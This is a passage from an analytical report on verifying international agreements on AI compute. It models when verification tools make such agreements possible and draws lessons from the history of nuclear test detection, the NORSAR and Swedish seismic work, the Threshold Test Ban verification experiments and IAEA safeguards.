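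In the model, if inspections exposed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. State A would know at once if State B began to arm, and could respond as it would have without an agreement. The most valuable verification tool may therefore be one that exposes fewer secrets, even if it detects no more cheating than existing methods.

### How do AI data centres compare with other technologies?

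*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, to find which make this problem worst. It rates each on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is likely to reveal many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

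| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles: intercontinental missiles since 1970 | Exposure is the main obstacle: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Detection is the main obstacle: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", with both obstacles: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing without inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, states could accept these inspections because nuclear plants are largely isolated from other military and economic activities, so inspectors would see little else of value.

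Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones unless inspectors can examine how they work inside, and states will not allow this if they use the same algorithms throughout their armed forces and economies. Predicting how a model will behave is even harder than telling whether it is military. INF inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but inspectors cannot tell by looking at a model's weights whether it will escalate a conflict, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out.

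An agreement about compute is easier to verify in one respect, because the threshold between States A and B applies to every large training run, military or civilian, so A does not need to know what the model is for. A large data centre also takes time to build and is hard to hide, somewhat like a battleship. But an outside observer cannot tell whether the chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Data centres are also highly integrated, because the same chips may serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A rule about the number and size of large data centres therefore seems to belong with warships in the table, while a rule about what the chips compute belongs in the dead zone unless the tools can limit what inspectors see.

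This placement is a judgement that Vaynman and Volpe's evidence cannot settle, because they left out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Their comparison therefore does not test how well states could control AI chips.

A technology can also become easier to control. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles, which the Soviet Union had begun to place in underground silos, well away from the launch pads for its space rockets. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised such physical differences. Both explanations could be right, since the silos still had to be photographed, but they suggest different priorities for AI. If the physical differences mattered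 more, States A and B might gain more from changing how they build data centres than from buying better sensors. For example, they could arrange chips in small groups with slow outside connections, as Scher and Thiergart propose, or move military work to separate sites.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the theory. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a state gains 10 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 15 if the other side catches it. If p is the chance of detection, the expected gain from cheating is

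10(1 − p) − 15p = 10 − 25p.

This is zero when p is 0.4, so the agreement needs at least a 0.4 chance of detection. The agreement is worth 3 to each state, before counting the secrets that inspections expose. Suppose the exposure reduces this value by 10p, because catching more cheating means showing inspectors more. Each state then gains 3 − 10p, which is positive only when p is below 0.3. No value of p meets both conditions, so the states cannot agree, even though both would benefit from an agreement that kept their secrets safe.

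Now suppose that a better tool halves the cost of exposure to 5p. Each state gains 3 − 5p, so any p from 0.4 up to 0.6 works. (At exactly 0.6, the exposure cancels the whole benefit.) The states would do best to choose 0.4, where each loses 2 in exposed secrets and keeps a gain of 1. Other changes to the starting case would have different effects:

| Change | Minimum p | Maximum p | Is an agreement possible? |
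|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Exposure costs 8p instead of 10p | 0.4 | 0.375 | No |
| Exposure costs 5p instead of 10p | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| A state loses 30 if caught, instead of 15 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Yes |
| The agreement is worth 5 to each state, instead of 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |

A small improvement in the tool may achieve nothing, since cutting exposure by a fifth still doesn't make an agreement possible. A better tool is also only one way to make one possible. Heavier penalties would work with existing inspections, so a state that could punish cheating, perhaps by cutting off the supply of chips, might contribute as much as a toolmaker. Spying would also reduce how much inspections need to detect. If each state's intelligence service had a 0.2 chance of catching the other cheating, and inspections worked independently of it, inspections would need only a 0.25 chance to bring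 the combined chance to 0.4. The loss from exposed secrets would then be 2.5, which is less than the agreement is worth.

The example is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model. It treats exposure as a fixed loss, whereas in their model, State B fears that State A will break the agreement and use what it has learned. The example also assumes that both states know the numbers and agree on them, which real governments rarely would.

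### Who keeps the value that a tool creates?

In the example, the better tool creates a total gain of 2, or 1 for each state. The gain goes first to the states that make the agreement, and the toolmaker must bargain for a share. Coe and Vaynman's results depend only on whether a gain exists, so their theory does not predict who gets the gain. The toolmaker's share depends on what A and B could do without the toolmaker.

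Suppose a third country, State C, makes the tool and nobody else can make anything comparable. A and B would give up almost the whole gain of 2, in money or in concessions, to keep their agreement. If a rival supplier has a less effective tool whose exposure costs 7p, A and B could reach an agreement without C that is worth 0.2 to each of them, so they would pay C no more than 1.6 for the better tool. If someone publishes an equally good design that A and B can build cheaply, C can charge almost nothing. C's tool is equally useful in all three situations, but C's leverage depends on how hard the tool is to replace.

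If State A wants the agreement too, it can less credibly threaten to withhold its verification tool, because it would lose its own gain along with B's. B might also suspect that A had built in a hidden way to collect secrets. An open design that both sides can inspect, as Baker and colleagues propose for network taps, would address that suspicion but would be easy to copy. Making a verification tool trustworthy may therefore reduce its maker's leverage. In the INF negotiations, the two sides were still arguing about inspections after they had settled the limits on missiles, so the American sensor probably did more to complete the treaty than to improve its terms for the United States.

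State C could instead act as a trusted third party, reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that one rival might infiltrate such a third party, as American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

### Why might the leading state refuse?

A state that expects a lasting lead may not want any agreement. Suppose State A is ahead in AI and believes that a few more years of unrestricted work would give it a permanent advantage. The agreement might then be worth −2 to A instead of 3. Even with a perfect verification tool that exposed no secrets, the agreement would leave A worse off. State B could offer concessions worth more than 2 to A, a kind of bargain that Coe and Vaynman's model allows. But A would have to believe that B would still honour them after catching up.

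*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China that closely resembles the one between A and B. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks such monitoring could appeal to both sides if neither expected a small lead to last and both feared a costly emergency response to a surprise. An agreement to give advance warning of large training runs restricts a leader less than a limit on its models, because both sides can keep developing them. However, even a warning would reduce the leader's advantage if the lead were large enough to be decisive. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to establish in September 2026 are less restrictive still, since they include no verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

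Some American opponents of arms control make the leader's case openly. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. Its publisher, the defence think tank NIPP (2026), argues that China favours AI arms control partly because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. NIPP also predicts that China would cheat while American companies obeyed the rules. Better verification could answer the concern about cheating but not the one about China's gain from a slowdown, because an agreement could help China catch up even if it complied fully.

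Demand for verification tools may therefore depend on how close the race is, which a toolmaker cannot control. Many scholars believe rivals need to be roughly equal before they will limit their weapons. Vaynman and Volpe accept that this may be true but doubt that equality would be enough for technologies in the dead zone.

### Can better verification make agreement harder?

Daley mainly argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. State B restricts access to its records because it fears what State A might infer from them. This leaves A less certain that B is complying. Opponents of the agreement in A's government use the uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and gives B more to fear. AI speeds up this cycle because the software that helps A find violations also helps it discover B's secrets.

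Even simple records could reveal a lot. Signed computing totals might show how often a laboratory begins new experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A could combine these records with satellite images, power readings, job advertisements and equipment purchases. It could also store the records and analyze them later with better AI, so B would have to guess what A might eventually learn from them.

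The worked example shows how a more powerful monitor could destroy an agreement. Suppose A and B are using the tool that causes 5p of harm by exposing secrets. New software then makes the same data 50 per cent more likely to reveal a violation, but triples the harm from the secrets that the data expose. At the original setting, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the harm rises from 2 to 6, which is 10p again. Reducing the amount of data will not help, because any setting that deters cheating exposes too much.

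Politics could have the same effect without any change in the technology. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which found that instruments have measurable error rates, but politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. In 1963, for example, they disputed how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. If opponents persuaded State A to insist on a 0.7 chance of detection, even the better tool would not be enough, because it works only up to 0.6. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) likewise argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expects the same for AI.

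Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the compliance signal, such as confirmation that State B made no undeclared training run, from B's other secrets. B should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed, without having to trust inspectors to ignore everything else. Researchers should also test how much the system reveals when a verifier asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites work that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but he says success against a determined state is conjecture.

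*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a commercial design for verifying the answers that AI services send to their customers, specifies what each proof may reveal. The list includes the information that such services already provide, the timing of model updates, and a public log of outages. The design deliberately omits the total number of requests, which could show how busy the service was, and does not reveal which machine handled each request. A government could use a similar list to decide whether monitoring was safe. But it might object to items that a company would accept, since model updates and outages are close to the information that worries Daley.

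### Do new sensors let states verify more while intruding less?

Daley accepts that satellites and remote sensors can reveal activity without putting inspectors inside sensitive sites, but he says this is only half of what has to be weighed. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) similarly warns that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because states also have to consider the harmful uses of the information.

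The optimistic claim is most convincing for evidence that State A can collect without State B's permission. Better satellite images of new data centres would raise the chance of detection without requiring B to open more of its buildings. The case for equipment inside a data centre depends on how much it exposes for each improvement in detection. A network tap could detect far more than a power sensor but still be less acceptable to B, unless fingerprinting or a trusted cluster convinced B that its secrets were safe.

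Daley's cycle is plausible, but he does not measure its strength. States can interrupt it by agreeing on a standard of proof and keeping to it. The INF negotiators did this partly by accepting less certainty. They understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from the narrower inspections, but judged that the inspections would still reveal enough.

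## What did states gain by learning to detect nuclear tests?

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Governments did not agree on such a ban until 1996. Several had invested in detection long before then, so their experience is a good test of the claim that verification technology gives states influence. The United States spent far more than anyone else, but its presidents failed to get the complete ban they apparently wanted. Sweden and Norway spent much less, and their scientists helped design the monitoring network that most of the world eventually accepted.

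### Why an explosion can look like an earthquake

A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris, and one in the ocean sends sound a long way through the water. Distant observers of a deep underground test may detect only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of conventional explosive. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size.

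A monitor has to detect seismic waves, work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, locate that event, and then decide what caused it. In 1958 experts accepted only one way to identify the cause. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations should first move down. This first movement was often too faint to distinguish from background vibration. A country under suspicion could also reverse the recorded direction at its own stations by switching a few wires, so Western experts would not rely on stations it ran.

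Seismologists found a much better method in the early 1960s. They compared the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread across its surface, because an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong interior waves. An American test in the Aleutian Islands, for instance, had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while a comparable earthquake would have measured about 6.1. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the earthquake's surface waves would have been about 160 times larger (10^2.2).

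This discovery came too late to affect the negotiations of 1958 to 1963, which relied on the direction of first motion, very few recordings of underground explosions, and a lot of extrapolation.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first study whether anyone could monitor a ban, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July. Soviet leaders regarded the meeting as a formality before a treaty and included a senior diplomat in their delegation, while the Americans sent scientists to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

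Underground explosions were the hardest to detect, and they determined how many monitoring posts the system needed, according to Physics Today. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could handle underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. The conference recommended a version of his system.

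The experts left unclear who would work at the posts and how an international body would decide when to send inspectors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces much of the later dispute to these points. Still, the report was encouraging enough for the three nuclear powers to begin negotiations in October 1958 and suspend testing.

The technical agreement lasted only a few months. In January 1959 American negotiators presented data from a new series of tests, Hardtack II, and said that the Geneva system would work reliably only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year that monitors could not distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. Romney had overestimated how many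 earthquakes occur, underestimated how well a network could detect them, and overestimated the size of the explosion that would produce a given magnitude.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, also objected, calculating that a state could reduce a test's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding the bomb inside a huge underground cavity. An American review panel soon estimated that a tenfold reduction was more likely. Soviet delegates were outraged that a country supposedly seeking a treaty had spent money on ways to cheat.

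American expertise therefore gave the United States a mostly negative kind of influence. It had more data than anyone else and could use them to reopen a proposal it had come to regret, as Time reported. The Soviet delegates tried to exclude the new data on procedural grounds, but they also made good technical criticisms, which they could not have made without their own seismologists. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two most useful explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also averaged in readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves, and this made the explosions look smaller.

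### What did the Vela programme buy?

The review panel, chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, also recommended a large research programme. The American government had been spending about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The Department of Defense started the programme, soon named Vela, in September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that Vela's seismic branch had spent about $450 million by 1970.

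Vela paid for about 125 standard earthquake stations in more than 60 countries, and for seismic arrays, which are groups of instruments whose recordings a computer combines. When the computer adjusts for the time a wave takes to cross the array, the signals add together while much of the background noise cancels out. In the ideal case, where the noise at each instrument is independent, combining n instruments improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of n. Going from 10 instruments to 100, as Berkner's panel recommended, would improve the ratio about threefold.

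The programme soon showed that some earlier estimates had been too pessimistic. The estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40, and the number above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170. Stations far outside France's test site in Algeria detected a French explosion in May 1962. An American test in a New Mexico salt dome produced unexpectedly strong signals, but analysts who did not know its location would have placed it about 130 kilometres underground, much too deep for an explosion.

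This money was well spent whether or not a treaty followed, because the United States needed to know what other countries were testing. Earthquake research also benefited, and data from the new stations contributed to the theory of plate tectonics. But a government can benefit from knowing more without gaining leverage over another government. Whether Vela helped American diplomats has to be judged by what they were able to negotiate.

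### Three inspections or seven?

Seismometers could not identify every event, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained ones. The Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The two sides narrowed their differences over three years, according to Burr and Montford, Richards and Zavales, and Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | American demand for inspections in the Soviet Union each year | Soviet position |
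|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Up to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. (The figures seven and three also came up in parallel talks about how many automatic seismic stations each side would accept, which has caused some confusion.)

Better seismology explains part of the fall in the American demand for inspections. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, described the original reasoning in a letter of February 1963. The United States had originally wanted one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events. Soviet scientists had claimed that no more than 60 such events occurred each year, which would mean 12 inspections, while American estimates of about 100 would mean 20. Dean told his Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, that research under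 Vela allowed the United States to accept fewer inspections.

By August 1962, new data suggested that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year at magnitude 4.75 or above. Inspecting one in five would have meant two or three inspections a year, the same number the Soviets offered. This comparison is not quite fair to the Americans, who had dropped the 4.75 threshold to propose a complete ban, because smaller events were much more common. Even so, the American request for seven inspections is hard to derive from seismology. *Towards a Test Ban*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, observed at the time that by asking for seven, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections.

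Dean had a more practical objection to three inspections. If a government had only two or three to last a year, it would always want to keep one in reserve, and each request would start an argument about whether it could use the others. Kuznetsov claimed that Dean had offered to accept three, but Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied it and said that he had called two or three unacceptable. Vela could supply better estimates of earthquakes, but it could not resolve a dispute over what a negotiator had said.

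Better American instruments reduced the number of inspections that Washington wanted, but they did not remove the Soviet objection to inspections. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the fear of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a complete test ban even if Washington and Moscow had agreed on the number of inspections. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that nuclear superiority depended on continued testing, and their opposition could have defeated a treaty in the Senate.

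In August 1963 the three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty contained no verification provisions, because each side could detect such tests by its own means. It did not cover ordinary underground tests. Kennedy promised an extensive underground testing programme to win the support of the Joint Chiefs. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

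### Britain's seat in the talks

Britain was the only other country in the three-power negotiations. It had tested nuclear weapons since 1952, so a test ban without it would have been incomplete. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* records that Canadian experts took part in the Western team at the 1958 conference. Technical knowledge was enough for a place there, but Canada had no bomb and did not get a seat when the three powers began to negotiate a treaty.

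Once in the talks, Britain did benefit from its expertise, because Penney's plan gave the other delegations a credible number between the Soviet and American proposals. He had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, so even this technical authority came partly from owning weapons. Britain later ran its own seismic research programme and built medium-sized arrays at home and in Canada, India and Australia.

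British research sometimes worked against British policy. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted a complete ban, but in 1959 his scientists exploded small charges in cavities, and the results seemed to support Latter's theory about hiding tests. The scientists may well have been right to report these results, but the findings strengthened the case against the ban. Macmillan probably had his greatest influence through political appeals, which helped bring the parties back to negotiations in 1962 after the Geneva talks had collapsed.

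Britain could not persuade either superpower to compromise enough on inspections. For the British government, the partial treaty represented "the failure of larger hopes", according to an article published by the United Nations. Britain's compromise proposal, respected delegation and network of seismic arrays gave it a say in the negotiations, but nothing it could threaten to withhold.

### Sweden and the Group of Scientific Experts

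Sweden had no nuclear weapons and was not part of the three-power talks. It entered the negotiations in 1962 as one of eight non-aligned members of a new disarmament committee in Geneva. It got the seat because it was neutral, several years before it had a major seismic station.

The Swedish government then tried to make the seat more useful. In 1966 it invited scientists from countries including Japan, India, Australia and Canada to exchange information on detecting underground tests, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid*. Three years later it opened an observatory at Hagfors, run by the national defence research agency, FOA. The observatory had three stations in a triangle, according to *Digitization and analysis of printed seismograms from aftershocks of the Novaya Zemlya* by Hellesen, Persson and Gibbons. FOA had some relevant experience, because it had studied in the 1940s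 how Sweden might build a nuclear weapon, according to *Physics Today*.

In 1976 the disarmament committee accepted a Swedish proposal to create the Group of Scientific Experts, which would work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events but would not negotiate the test ban itself. This narrow mandate let scientists from both sides of the Cold War keep working when the political talks stalled. The group lasted 20 years, and Sweden's Ola Dahlman chaired it from 1983 to 1996, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ola Dahlman*. He then chaired the verification working group of the body that prepares for the test-ban treaty.

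The group also ran worldwide trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 onward, in which many countries exchanged seismic recordings and processed them together. Treaty negotiators relied heavily on the results when they designed the monitoring network. By then, Dahlman and his colleagues had spent years learning which arrangements worked, and no government could have acquired that experience quickly after negotiations began.

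Sweden's neutrality and technology both contributed to its role. Neutrality alone was not enough, since Burma and Ethiopia also had non-aligned seats on the committee but played no comparable part in designing the system. Technology alone would probably not have been enough either, because an American chair would have found it harder to gain Soviet trust. Sweden gained influence over the design of a treaty system, but it could not make the superpowers want the treaty and had to wait until they did.

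### Norway's array and its American funding

Norway had something that money could not easily buy. Its rock was unusually good at carrying seismic waves from the Soviet Union. In 1967 the United States offered to pay for a very large array there, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1968. The array, which became known as NORSAR, opened in 1970. (The same name now refers to the research institute that operates it.)

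It originally had 22 groups of instruments spread over an area 110 kilometres across, and its builders needed agreements with 750 landowners. The American Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which also managed Vela, and the US Air Force paid the Norwegian defence research establishment 41 million kroner to build it, which Ringdal and colleagues put at roughly 400 million kroner in today's money. The sum excluded the instruments and computers, which came directly from the United States.

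The Americans wanted to study Soviet tests and to learn how visible their own were. Sverre Lodgaard, a Norwegian disarmament scholar, explains that if the array missed an American test, Soviet monitors would presumably miss it too. Norway insisted that the work be open. The agreement allowed data sharing, and the computer centre stood outside the defence establishment's fence.

Norway supplied the site, but it depended on the arrangement more than the United States, which paid for it. Either government could end the agreement with a year's notice, which in theory gave Norway some leverage, but the United States had alternatives, including a larger array in Montana. In 1976 ARPA decided to concentrate on a worldwide network of single stations and cut its support, and Norway had to reduce the size of its array.

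Norwegian scientists recovered by developing a smaller array with American colleagues. The array, which opened in 1985, used high-frequency waves from events up to 3,000 kilometres away. Finland and Germany soon built similar arrays, which spread Norway's design and reputation but made its own array less special. Publishing a verification tool can likewise increase the maker's influence while reducing the maker's leverage.

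Norway's longest-lasting gain was a role for its scientists in international work on verification. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was scientific secretary of the Group of Scientific Experts throughout its existence, and his colleagues took part in the technical side of the treaty negotiations. Norway was a member of NATO, so it did not get this role by being neutral. Geography and American money made the role possible, and NORSAR's own research kept it valuable after American priorities changed. Ringdal and his co-authors spent much of their careers at NORSAR and have an obvious reason to emphasise its importance, but some of their evidence does not depend on their opinion. In 2000, for example, the original array became the first station that the treaty's technical staff certified.

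### Canada's verification research programme

Canada's large territory and old, stable rock make it a good place to detect distant explosions. Britain built a seismic array near Yellowknife, in northern Canada, in the early 1960s for this reason. The array gave Canadian scientists experience with advanced equipment that another country had designed, and Norwegian scientists gained similar experience a few years later.

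In 1983 the Canadian government created a verification research programme in its foreign ministry, with a budget of about C$1 million a year. The programme supported seismic research on nuclear testing, as well as studies of how satellites might verify limits on weapons in space and on conventional forces. Canada also modernised the Yellowknife array in the late 1980s, and the station later joined the test-ban network.

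Canada used this expertise to advocate for verification at the United Nations, and a Canadian diplomat chaired a UN expert study on it that finished in 1990. This was a respectable result for a small budget. But Canada did not become an intermediary between the superpowers, and it never built the satellite system it had studied, so no country came to depend on Canadian satellites for verification. Yellowknife's role in the test-ban network owes much to its location. The programme's work on general verification methods brought Canada a reputation and a place on committees, a weaker form of influence than Sweden gained by leading one project for decades.

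### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, and in the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The dispute was largely about how to convert seismic magnitude into explosive yield.

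Seismologists later found that the relationship differed between the main test sites. With yield Y in kilotons, Richards and Zavales give these formulas:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

East Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would estimate a yield of about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty by a wide margin. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference between the sites but could not agree on how much. They needed either seismic measurements from inside the Soviet Union or a Soviet explosion of known yield.

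In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the scientists recorded earthquakes and background vibration, and later some chemical explosions. They found that there was little background vibration and that the rock carried high-frequency waves very efficiently, which suggested that nearby stations could detect very small tests.

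The political result was at least as important. For decades Soviet leaders had treated foreign monitoring near their test sites as espionage, and now American scientists were operating equipment close to the main one. The technology had improved, but simple seismic stations had existed in 1963. The biggest change was in the Soviet leadership. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a test ban and was willing to accept foreign monitors to get it.

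The two governments carried out their own Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada that August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Both explosions were close to the treaty limit. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. The two sides also recorded the explosions with seismometers.

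Each country obtained a direct measurement at the other's test site, which it could use to correct its remote readings of other explosions. The teams also learned how to work in places that had been closed to foreigners. But the cable method was intrusive, because foreign specialists had to set up equipment near a nuclear device. Many seismologists thought that properly calibrated remote measurements would have been adequate for the treaty.

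The experiment gave negotiators practical procedures for a new verification protocol, which the two governments signed in June 1990. The protocol allowed each country to directly measure the other's tests if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and to carry out inspections and seismic monitoring on the other's territory. These measures overcame the American objection to ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

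Smaller countries contributed to the science behind this dispute but did not control the outcome. The formula for Kazakhstan comes from a 1992 paper by Ringdal, the British seismologist Peter Marshall and the American Ralph Alewine. Norway and Britain had the data and expertise to help resolve a disagreement between superpowers, but only the superpowers could grant access to the test sites.

### A network that works without a treaty in force

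Formal negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three. The treaty's monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, the same number as the land-based posts in the 1958 plan, but with far better technology. Fifty of the stations send data continuously, and the other 120 send recordings on request. Other networks detect sound in the oceans and atmosphere or collect radioactive particles and gases.

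The system will have 337 facilities when complete, and 303 were certified by November 2021. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, whose yield was well below the five kilotons that the 1958 experts had aimed to detect. States have spent roughly $1 billion on the system, and the organisation that runs it has an annual budget of about $130 million. States also use the data for other purposes, such as tsunami warnings.

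The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. By the end of 2023, eight of them, including the United States and China, had never ratified it, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not even signed. The American Senate rejected ratification in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification, but a better monitoring network does not give governments that want the option to test a new reason to give it up. The treaty has nevertheless helped to establish a norm against testing, and only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

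The network's design limits the leverage of the countries that helped to create it. Members share the data, so neither Norway nor Sweden can sell access to other governments or withhold it as punishment. But states still benefit from having their own experts, because the international staff process the data and the treaty leaves states to decide whether a suspicious event was a violation. NORSAR gives the Norwegian government more detailed assessments than the staff can offer, including estimates for the North Korean tests.

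Maintaining this expertise takes funding even after diplomatic interest fades. NORSAR's foreign ministry funding fell for many years after 1999, and its managers only recently restored it to the 1999 level in real terms. By then Norway had spent half a century learning to monitor nuclear tests, and that knowledge would have been hard to replace if the ministry had let it disappear.

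## What do nuclear safeguards and warhead inspections show about who controls the checks?

Seismologists can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but checking whether a power company is diverting plutonium or whether a sealed container holds a real warhead requires access to buildings that the inspected side owns. These checks therefore depend on that side's consent and on equipment that both sides trust. Countries that sold reactors and fuel often made consent a condition of the sale, but nobody has had similar leverage over the owners of warheads.

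### From declaration to inspection

Safeguards are the IAEA's system for checking that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

A state first declares what it has. It gives the IAEA the design of each plant, then reports its stocks and any changes. Krawec describes the basic record, an itemised list showing the type, quantity, form and location of all the material at a plant. The IAEA uses material accounting to check whether anything is missing:

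unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

A plant that begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 150 should have 550 left. If inspectors measure 545, someone has to explain the 5-kilogram gap. A thief may have taken the plutonium, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium.

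Measurement error matters more in a large plant. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, a 1 per cent error could hide 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Compute accounting has the same weakness in a very large data centre.

The IAEA therefore supplements accounting with seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras, which record what happens around it. If both are undisturbed, inspectors may not need to measure the contents again. During a visit, they count containers, test a random selection with radiation detectors and send small samples to a laboratory. Analysts compare the results with the state's reports and with outside evidence such as satellite images, and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec thinks the system works because of this constant cross-checking.

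In the early 2020s the IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget, plus voluntary contributions, on safeguards at more than 1,300 plants and other locations. The €150 million would buy about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each. The United States pays around a quarter of the regular budget and since 1977 has run a programme that supplies the IAEA with equipment and experts. American laboratories have therefore played a large part in designing the checks, although the IAEA's own staff carry them out.

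### What Iraq left out of its declarations

The IAEA distinguishes between a correct declaration, in which every entry is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues started from this distinction when they divided up the verifier's task for AI. Until 1991 inspectors concentrated on correctness. They regularly checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment, partly in buildings on the same site that the inspectors did not visit. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

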